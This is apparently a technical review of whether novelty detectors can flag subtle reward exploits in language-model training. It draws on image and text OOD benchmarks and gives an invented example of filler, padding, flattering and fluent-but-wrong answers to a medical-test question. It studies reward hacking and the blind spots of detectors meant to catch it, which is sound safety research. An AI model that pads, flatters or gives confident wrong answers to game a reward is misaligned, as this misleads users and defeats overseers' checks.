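# Near-distribution novelty detection and subtle reward exploits in language model outputs

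## What a novelty detector does and what a reward exploit in text looks like

Novelty detection is the task of telling whether a new item comes from the same source as a set of reference data. Machine-learning researchers mostly study it as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Data from the reference source are called in-distribution. Data are out-of-distribution when they come from a source that mostly produces items of a kind that almost never appears in the reference data.

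Novelty detection matters for language models because developers train them to earn a reward, and the models can find answers that score highly without being good. Researchers call these answers reward exploits, or reward hacks. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that pools material from eleven public datasets, describes the problem as earning high measured reward without completing the intended task. A novelty detector could catch exploits that look unlike ordinary answers before anyone knows what to look for, but it may miss those that look almost ordinary.

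### Training against a reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations, which are sample answers that people wrote. They then collect preferences by having an annotator compare two answers to a prompt x and mark the better one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that people find it easier to choose between answers than to write good ones, so preferences are cheaper to gather at scale.

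From these pairs a second network, the reward model, learns to give any prompt and answer a single number, r(x, y). It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs the number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the two scores are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of picking A. If A scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

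In the last stage developers freeze the reward model and train the language model, now called the policy, to raise its score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model that the policy started from. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that does not change the policy. The model writes N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

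Either way, the search for high scores leads to over-optimization: past a certain point, a higher score no longer means a better answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. As a reward model chose among more candidate answers, the accuracy of its choices peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates.

### Why flag unfamiliar answers

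Developers can be confident in a reward model only on the kinds of answer they have tested it on. On other kinds, its score is an extrapolation that nobody has compared with human judgement, and training still pushes the policy towards answers that score highly. A detector that marks unfamiliar answers would let developers give those scores less weight or send the answers to a person. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposed anomaly detection for policies that exploit a badly specified reward, and offered several baseline detectors.

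Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the premise. They sorted the answers a policy wrote during training by whether each token (a word or piece of a word) had support in the reward model's training data. A token had support if a model of that data gave it a probability above zero. They then paired each answer with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model preferred the same answer as a stronger "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where chance would give 50%.

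The drop is a good argument for flagging. Even at the higher figure, though, roughly one comparison in four went wrong among answers that this test passed as familiar, and the test would not flag an exploit among them.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, says that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the developers turned to prompts from the reward model's preference data. The reward model is familiar with these prompts, but the answers can still drift away from the ones it was trained on. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), therefore advises engineers to watch for answers with unusually high reward and weak independent validation.

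### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A novelty detector scores how much an input x differs from the reference data and flags x if the score reaches a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines this condition as S(x) ≥ λ, where S(x) is the score and λ is the threshold. Whoever runs the detector chooses λ.

The novelty score S can be the squared prediction error of a small network, as in the detector that Yu and colleagues built. They train this separate network to predict the reward model's internal activations for an answer, using only typical answers, so it predicts well on similar answers and badly on others. They then subtract a multiple of the error from each answer's reward, without setting a threshold, and keep the answer with the highest result. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%.

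Two figures summarize how well a detector works. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random novel item above a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR@95 is the share of ordinary items that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel ones. When exploits are rare, even a moderate FPR@95 means that most flags are wrong. For example, if 100 of 10,000 answers are exploits and FPR@95 is 40%, the detector catches 95 exploits but also flags 3,960 harmless answers, so about one flag in 43 is correct.

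These definitions treat novel items as the positive class, as Zhang and colleagues do. Some papers, including *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024), treat ordinary items as the positive class instead. FPR@95 is then the share of novel items accepted as ordinary when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary items. Switching conventions generally changes FPR@95 but leaves AUROC the same.

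### Near and far

Novel data can differ from the reference data a lot or a little. In the first version of the image benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the reference data only in meaning, while far-OOD images also come from an obviously different domain. If the reference data is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, then photographs of other objects are near-OOD, and handwritten digits or patches of texture are far-OOD. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) still uses this division.

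The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD data is less firm than it looks. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so many kinds of object that few others are obviously different, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel datasets into near and far by how badly existing detectors did on them. The finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD data is therefore partly true by construction on that benchmark. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead uses a score based on how readily a group of classifiers confuses the novel images with each known class. Under its cut-off, a pair of datasets can count as both near and far, because the novel images resemble some known classes and not others.

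Zhang and colleagues also give a strict definition of OOD, under which nearly all of the novel source's probability must lie where the reference source has none. No policy meets this definition when the reference source is the model it started from, because a language model gives every possible string nonzero probability. For text, the definition must therefore require "almost none" instead of "none", which makes OOD a matter of degree.

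### One prompt, four exploits

In an invented example, a user writes that they tested positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and that the test catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. The user then asks, "So I'm 99% likely to have it, right?"

| Answer | Text (invented) | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | No. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 999 also test positive. So 99 of 1,098 positives are real, about 9%. | Nothing |
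| Repeated filler | Great question about the test! The test is an important test. It is important to note that the test is important. The test is… | It contains no answer |
| Padding | The good answer, followed by a history of screening, the same sum in other words, a list of key points and a summary, at four times the length | The extra text earns score and adds nothing the user needs |
| Flattery | Yes, and you've gone straight to the number that matters. With a test this accurate, a positive result means you are 99% likely to have the disease. | It confirms the user's mistake |
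| Fluent wrong answer | No. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So 99 of 198 positives are real, about 50%. | 1% of 99,900 is 999 |

The four bad answers are exploits only if the reward model scores them at least as highly as the good one. This is easy to imagine for three of them. Wang and colleagues list padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning among the main forms of reward hacking in language models, and attribute padding to raters who mistake length for thoroughness. Developers can also test for such weaknesses directly. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) compares a reward model's scores for two answers that differ in only one trait, such as when one is three to four times as long or has a more confident tone.

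Yu and colleagues give a real example of a fluent wrong answer. Their example, a solution to a word problem about laundry, sets out its steps neatly but misreads whose laundry to halve and arrives at 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 candidates, and with the novelty penalty it dropped to 996th. The researchers think it probably stood out because it lacked the required format for the final answer. If they are right, the same mistake in the proper format might have gone undetected.

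### Two claims and three measures of nearness

The worry about subtle exploits assumes both that detectors are weak on near-OOD data and that reward exploits are near-OOD. Detectors might be poor at spotting small differences, but this does little harm if exploits turn out to be glaring. Even if exploits are close to good answers, detectors for text might handle small differences better than detectors for images do. "Near" must also mean the same thing in both claims. Weakness on photographs of unfamiliar objects implies little about answers that merely read well. If "near" just means "hard for detectors", the claim about detectors is true by definition, and the worry depends entirely on the claim about exploits.

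At least three measures of nearness are in use for text. One is probability under the reference model, the model that the policy started from. An answer is near if that model could easily have written it. A small, decisive error can have little effect on this measure. Suppose the reference model gives the false "99" in the last row of the table a probability of 1%, and the rest of the text is as predictable as the good answer. The error lowers the answer's log-probability by 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.08 nats per token in a 60-token answer. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a policy can take on a flattering tone while barely changing the KL divergence. Padding differs because every added token, however bland, lowers the probability of the whole answer.

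Another measure is distance in a reward model's internal features. Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer lies from the mean of the reference answers, scaled by their spread in each direction. Their reference answers come from the fine-tuned model before reward training, and they report that hacked answers are pronounced outliers. That counts against the claim that exploits are near the reference answers, at least for the exploits they studied, which they identified with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the distance reflects only what the reward model represents. If nothing in the network represents whether 1% of 99,900 is 999, the good answer and the fluent wrong one will have almost the same features.

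The third measure is how closely the output resembles a good answer to a human reader. A reader can see at a glance that filler is not a good answer, and can at least notice padding. But flattery may please the reader it misleads, and the false sum looks right to anyone who does not redo it.

Measures of novelty can disagree even when they come from the same reward models. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on preference data at three strengths of restraint, each keeping it closer to its starting point than the last. With more restraint, the policy's answers lay closer to the centre of the reward models' training data, as measured in one reward model's features. Yet ensemble disagreement, the spread of scores among three separately trained reward models, rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, which would suggest that the answers had become less familiar.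 This is weak evidence, because three settings fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the caption to the paper's diagram describes the answers as far from the training data, while the measurements put them nearer.

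## How large the gap is on image benchmarks

Most of the evidence that novelty detectors do worse on near-OOD data comes from image classification, where researchers can run dozens of detectors on the same images. The gap reaches 20 points of AUROC on one benchmark but only a few points on another, and some detectors do slightly better on near images than on far ones.

### What OpenOOD v1.5 compares

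Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 detection methods on four sets of reference images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it. For each set, a detector has to distinguish new images of the known classes from images of other things.

| Reference data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
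|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images. The iNaturalist images show plants, and OpenImage-O contains images selected from a large public photo collection.

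Some earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images, which inflates the scores. Zhang and colleagues set aside novel images for tuning, from categories that do not appear in the test. They also removed supposedly novel test images that showed a known class, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet in the CIFAR-10 test.

### Four novelty scores

A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The network ResNet-50, for example, produces 2,048 of them. Its last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logit z_k, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

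p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Maximum softmax probability, the simplest detector, treats an image as novel when the classifier is not confident in any class. The novelty score is S(x) = −max_k p_k.

The energy score, S(x) = −log Σ_k e^(z_k), is computed directly from the logits and keeps information that softmax discards. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 4 and 4, and another has 6, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the top class 99.5% in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy scores are about −10 and −6, so the second image counts as more novel. This helps if the classifier produces larger logits for the kinds of image it saw in training.

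The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the image's features to those of its Nth closest reference image, where the developer chooses N. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the reference data, but the developer has to store the reference images' features.

The Mahalanobis score uses the same kind of distance that Miao and colleagues applied to reward-model features, but measures it to the mean of each class:

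S(x) = min_k (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k)

Here f is the image's feature vector, μ_k is the mean for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within classes. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary images hardly vary. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a deviation of 10 units adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second.

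### Near and far scores on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues report these AUROC figures for ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50 as the classifier:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.21 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 13.58 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.10 | 90.18 | 19.08 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.25 | 18.81 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 20.60 |
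| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 17.57 |
| ASH on a classifier trained with AugMix | 82.16 | 96.05 | 13.89 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features are from the main directions of variation in the reference data. ASH sets most of the features to zero and adjusts the rest before computing the energy score. AugMix is a training method that blends each photograph with distorted copies of itself.

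If a detector's scores for ordinary and novel images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 76% means the centres are one standard deviation apart, so the curves overlap heavily. At 96%, the centres are about 2.5 standard deviations apart.

Progress on far images has not fully carried over to near ones. Compared with softmax, ASH gains 10.5 points on far images and 2.2 on near ones. ViM and nearest neighbour score higher than softmax on far images but lower on near ones. Zhang and colleagues find that near scores tend to rise with far scores, but more slowly, across all the methods they tested on ImageNet-1K. They suggest this is partly because developers designed and evaluated their methods mostly on far-OOD data.

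*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raised the near score with a detector called SCALE. It multiplies all of an image's features by e^r before computing the energy score, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest 15%. Ordinary images tend to have a larger r, so the multiplication moves their energy scores away from those of novel images. SCALE reaches 81.36 on near images and 96.53 on far ones. A related training method, ISH, fine-tunes the classifier for ten more passes through the data, giving more weight to training images with a large r. With ISH, the scores rise to 84.01 and 96.79.

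An AUROC of 84.01 means the detector still misorders 16% of near pairs, down from 24% with softmax. On far pairs, the error fell from 15% to 3%.

These are 2023 results for a single network that is small by current standards, so they do not show the limit of what detectors can do now. Zhang and colleagues also tested two larger pretrained systems. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, improved detection on both near and far images. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, clearly helped on far images but gave mixed results on near ones.

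More recent work also suggests that the low Mahalanobis figures are partly due to a fixable flaw. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 models and found that feature vectors vary widely in length, which violates the assumption behind the score. Rescaling the vectors to the same length consistently improved detection. Changing the classifier's training objective looks less promising. Genç et al. compared four objectives on ResNet-18, a smaller network, and found that the standard one, cross-entropy, gave the most consistent results on both near and far images.

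### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

Part of the ImageNet gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel datasets into near and far groups, and the sorting has changed between versions of the benchmark. *OpenOOD*, the first version, put only textures, handwritten digits and house numbers in the far group for ImageNet. Version 1.5 also puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in that group.

The CIFAR tests are a better check, because there the researchers grouped the datasets by what the images show and not by detectors' results. In this table, each cell gives the near AUROC and then the far AUROC:

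| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |

On CIFAR-10 the gap is 3 to 6 points. On CIFAR-100 it reverses for softmax and energy, which do slightly worse on digits, textures and scenes than on photographs of unfamiliar objects. A classifier can evidently be confident about an image that, to a person, looks nothing like its training data. The Mahalanobis score still has a gap of more than 10 points on CIFAR-100, so the gap depends on the detector as well as the images.

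Detectors can also do better on near images when developers know what kind of outliers to expect. One method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a set of example outliers. On CIFAR-100 it scores 88.30 on near images and 81.41 on far ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near score to the example outliers, which resemble one of the near test sets.

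The classifier's pretraining can matter even more. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) ran a near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The Mahalanobis score reached 74.91% with a network trained from scratch and 94.42% with a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. However, the pretraining collection may have contained the "novel" kinds of object, in which case the transformer had already learned to recognize them.

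On these benchmarks, detectors often do poorly when the novel images share most of their features with the reference images, and a better score on obvious novelty does not reliably mean that a detector handles such cases better. The results do not support a rule that nearer data are always harder to detect.

### Why detectors miss small differences

The most basic cause is overlap between the features of novel and ordinary images. If both produce the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. This can happen even when a person can easily tell the images apart, because a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes the classes it knows.

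In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Dogs and cats overlapped heavily in the network's features, since nothing in its task required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error on ImageNet comes from this kind of overlap. For each of several networks, they trained a linear classifier on features from both ordinary and novel images, which gave it information that no real novelty detector has. Even so, it could not cleanly separate the harder sets. The error fell only slowly as the networks got larger, and more than 5% remained on ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar objects, even with the largest DINOv2 model. They call this error irreducible for any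 detector that uses the features. That is too strong, because a non-linear detector might find a boundary that a linear one cannot, but the test does show that the information is hard to extract.

Another cause is that irrelevant variation can swamp a small difference. The Mahalanobis score is a sum over every direction in feature space:

Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

Here l_d is the image's departure from the class mean in direction d, and λ_d is the variance of ordinary images in that direction. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, each direction adds 1 on average for an ordinary image. With 2,048 directions, the total averages 2,048 and has a standard deviation of 64. A novel image might be ordinary in every direction except one, where it lies five standard deviations from the mean. That departure would be easy to see in that direction alone, but it adds only about 25 to the total, well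 within the total's normal variation.

Ren and colleagues found this pattern in real features. With CIFAR-100 as the reference data, CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance and looked ordinary in the rest. The remaining directions still made up a large part of the score. Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term:

S(x) = min_k [MD_k(f) − MD_0(f)]

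MD_k is the squared distance to class k, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a single distribution fitted to all the reference images. The two terms are nearly equal in directions where the classes do not differ, so their difference comes mostly from directions that distinguish the classes.

In a simulation where only one direction carried any information, switching to the relative version raised AUROC from 83.13% to 100%. On the CIFAR images, AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%. The gain was larger in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K results, from 55.44% to 76.99% on near images and from 74.25% to 86.38% on far ones. This halves the gap between near and far images, although the near score is only about a point above that of softmax. The relative version adds little once a network has good features. With the fine-tuned vision transformer, it scored 93.09%, slightly below the plain version.

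The subtraction also cannot identify which directions will matter for a new kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to help choose the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who does not know what kind of novelty to expect cannot choose them in advance.

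### Harmless changes also look novel

A detector may miss an unfamiliar object in an ordinary-looking photograph and still flag a familiar object because the photograph is blurred. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran what they call full-spectrum detection, which adds three sets of images of known classes to the ordinary test images. A good detector should not flag these added images. The first set covers 15 types of image corruption at five levels of severity, the second shows known objects in different styles, and the third contains new photographs collected to match the original ImageNet.

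Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near AUROC on ImageNet-1K. Softmax's near score fell from 76.02 to 60.79, and its far score fell from 85.23 to 72.32. MOS, which sorts images into broad groups before finer classes, lost the least, falling from 72.85 to 66.17. The best near score in this test, 69.66, came from combining AugMix with another detector.

These losses matter for detecting subtle exploits because harmless variation is common, and a detector can score a harmful change as less novel than a harmless one. Lowering the threshold to catch subtle novelty then flags many harmless changes too.

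Training on example outliers can make this problem worse. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 points. The method trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs, which also lowers its confidence on images it should still recognize.

### When novel and ordinary images share almost everything

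In standard near-OOD tests, the novel images usually come from a separate dataset, which may differ in small ways unrelated to the objects shown. A detector could use those differences to identify the novel images. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) removed this clue by splitting a single dataset. They withheld a random quarter of the classes as novel data and used the rest as reference data. This split, which they call adjacent OOD, is meant to maximize the overlap in features between the two groups. For example, in their facial expression data, the same face may appear in both groups with different expressions.

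They repeated the test with three random splits of each dataset. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Mahalanobis, network trained to match altered copies of an image | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Mahalanobis, network trained to recognize rotations | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
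| Best CLIP-based variant for each dataset | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

Networks trained without labels performed close to chance in most cases. Yang and colleagues call the cause label blindness. Training pushes a network to keep the information that helps with its task and discard the rest. A network that only has to match two altered copies of the same photograph can succeed by representing the person's identity but not their facial expression. They prove that if the training task is statistically independent of the labels, and the network keeps only what the task requires, its features contain no information about the labels, so any detector that uses those features must fail to notice a new label. Real tasks are rarely fully independent of the labels, so the proof shows how features can go wrong but does not rule out every detector trained without labels.

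The CLIP-based results fit this explanation, since the detector did well where its pretraining had covered the relevant distinction. Yang and colleagues point out that pretraining captions often named a car's make and model, whereas words such as "angry" also appeared with images without faces.

Yang and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels for most of the methods, which may have removed details that separate one car model from another. Some of the low scores could therefore be partly due to the low resolution.

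Adjacent OOD is the image task most similar to detecting the fluent wrong answer about the medical test. In both cases, detection depends on whether the network represents one small detail.

### Whether these scores measure novelty

Li and colleagues take the criticism further and argue that the standard scores measure the wrong thing, because none of them measures the probability that an image came from a different source. Softmax and energy reflect how strongly the classifier assigns an image to its known classes, while feature distances reflect how unusual the network's internal response is.

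A classifier can easily be unsure about an ordinary image, since many ImageNet photographs show several objects and more than one label could be right. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about novel images. On images of striped textures, which OpenOOD v1.5 counts as far-OOD, logit-based scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, these scores accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

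A perfect model of the reference data would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ordinary items follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel items one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags items with low probability under the true ordinary curve flags both tails, although nearly all the novel items are on the right. Its AUROC is about 86%. Flagging only large values would give 92%, but a developer would have to know which side the novel items were on.

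The same objection applies to methods that rely on disagreement among several models. Training the models on more reference data raises their confidence in how they label every input, including novel ones. Li and colleagues saw this in a small three-class experiment, where more training data made detection worse.

Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helps only with novelty that resembles the examples used to train that class. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of everything else were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognized bottles and cans as novel but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An extra class is therefore not much help against an exploit that nobody has seen before.

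Their argument explains why detectors fail, but the scores can still be useful. ISH reaches 96.79% on the far sets with an uncertainty score, so uncertainty is often a good stand-in for novelty, even though it is a different quantity. It is least reliable where novel items produce the same features as ordinary ones, and reward training may lead a policy towards answers like that.

### What the gap costs in false alarms

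AUROC can make a weak detector look more useful than it is, because it ignores how rare novel items are. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 items, 20 of which are novel. Xu and colleagues report an FPR@95 for ISH of 55.73% on near images and 15.62% on far ones. If novel items are the positive class in these rates, the detector catches 19 of the 20 in both cases. If the novel items are near, it also raises about 546 false alarms, so about one flag in 30 is correct. If they are far, it raises about 153, and about one flag in nine is correct.

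There is some doubt about this reading, because Xu and colleagues' own description of their measures counts ordinary items as positive. The rates would then be the share of novel items missed:

| Meaning of the reported rate | Novel items | Caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items flagged | Near | 19 | 546 |
| Ordinary items flagged | Far | 19 | 153 |
| Novel items missed | Near | 9 | 49 |
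| Novel items missed | Far | 17 | 49 |

Detection is much worse in the near case. The developer must either check more than half of all items to catch nearly every novel one, or keep false alarms manageable and miss about half of the novel items.

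## Whether the gap carries over to text

Text detectors also do worse on near-OOD data, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the detector. Detectors that score a text by its probability can do worse than chance on small changes, while those that use distances in a large language model's features may lose only a few points. Most of the high scores on near-OOD data come from tests where the novel text is about a new topic, which is a much bigger change than one false number in an otherwise good answer.

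### Changes of style and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic features, which help a classifier choose a label, and background features, which do not. If the task is to tell praise from criticism in film reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic and "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because the subject changes but the words used for praise stay much the same. A semantic shift introduces a meaning that the classifier has no label for, such as a request for a meal voucher sent to a flight-booking system.

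In most text tests, near-OOD means a semantic shift within one kind of text. The fluent wrong answer about the medical test is such a shift because it has the style and vocabulary of the good answer but a different meaning.

### Perplexity and classifier confidence

Arora and colleagues compared two detectors. One uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens))

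Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the reference data and treated high perplexity as a sign of novelty. For the other detector, they fine-tuned a network called RoBERTa as a classifier and used its maximum softmax probability.

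These are some of their AUROC figures:

| Reference data | Novel data | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on other topics | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
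| Longer film reviews | The same kind of review, edited to reverse its verdict | Semantic | 53.5 | 63.7 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 ordinary background pairs, and classifier confidence did better on both ordinary semantic pairs. The classifier misses background shifts because background features do not help it choose a label. These misses are often harmless. The classifier trained on short film reviews labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, against 93.8% of the film reviews, so its confidence was justified.

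The edited reviews in the last row most resemble a fluent wrong answer. Annotators changed as little of each review as they could while reversing its verdict, and neither detector did much better than chance on them. Arora and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on only the word counts from labelled examples of the novel text. It scored at least 96.7 on every ordinary background pair but only 77.5 on the edited reviews. Vocabulary alone can separate most of these datasets, so a detector can score well on them without detecting anything subtle.

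### Distance in a network's features

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured distances in RoBERTa's features without first fine-tuning it on the reference data. With posts from 20 internet newsgroups as the reference, the Mahalanobis score separated six other datasets perfectly and a seventh with an AUROC of 99.0. They then split a single news dataset by topic, so that the reference and novel stories came from the same source. The table compares these results with one of the far tests, which used sentence pairs from a dataset called RTE:

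| Network and score | Far: newsgroups against RTE | Near: unseen news topics |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 100.0 | 81.6 |
| Not fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 94.5 | 87.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis gap is 45 points, more than twice the largest gap in the ImageNet results. As with images, a detector can only use differences that the network represents, and here the network's features put all the news stories in one cluster, whatever their topic. Fine-tuning the network to sort stories by topic splits the cluster, which makes an unseen topic easier to detect. It also makes far detection worse, because text from other datasets then tends to fall between the topic clusters.

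Larger models represent more of these differences. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* For the near tests, they used short banking or travel requests to a virtual assistant and withheld half the request types. For example, "I would like to make a transfer" might be ordinary and "What is in my bank accounts?" novel. They scored each request by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors.

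| Model | Near: banking | Near: travel | Novel banking requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 89.1 | 88.7 | 58.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 20.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 96.4 | 97.8 | 14.7% |

The last column gives results with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary requests. On far data, every model scored at least 99.0 without fine-tuning, so the gap for the largest model was only about 1 to 4 points. Very similar requests still caused errors. For example, the fine-tuned model mistook "what is the balance on my bills" for a question about a bank balance.

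### Comparing two language models

A text can be improbable simply because it is long. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, correct for this by comparing a pretrained base model with a copy fine-tuned on the reference data:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Shortness and common words raise both probabilities, so their effects largely cancel. The remainder mostly reflects fine-tuning, which raises the probability of text like the reference data.

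The correction can make a large difference. With newsgroup posts as the reference and short film reviews as the novel text, the raw likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8 out of 100, while the ratio had 100.0. The raw likelihood did badly because the reviews were much shorter than the posts, which gave nearly all of them higher likelihoods and made them look less novel.

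On three near-distribution tests made of short user requests, the ratio from the 13-billion-parameter model scored 99.4, 99.5 and 91.5. The lowest score was on CLINC150, which has 150 known kinds of request. A method that also used the labels for those kinds scored 98.2 on the same test.

Zhang and colleagues presented these results at a conference in 2025. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still cites Liu and colleagues on detection with language models. By these measures, detectors now recognize new topics in short requests well. The survey also lists a separate "fine-grained" category for subtle differences among varied items, such as medical conditions that look alike. A false figure in a well-written answer belongs in that category. Of the text tests above, the edited film reviews come closest to this case.

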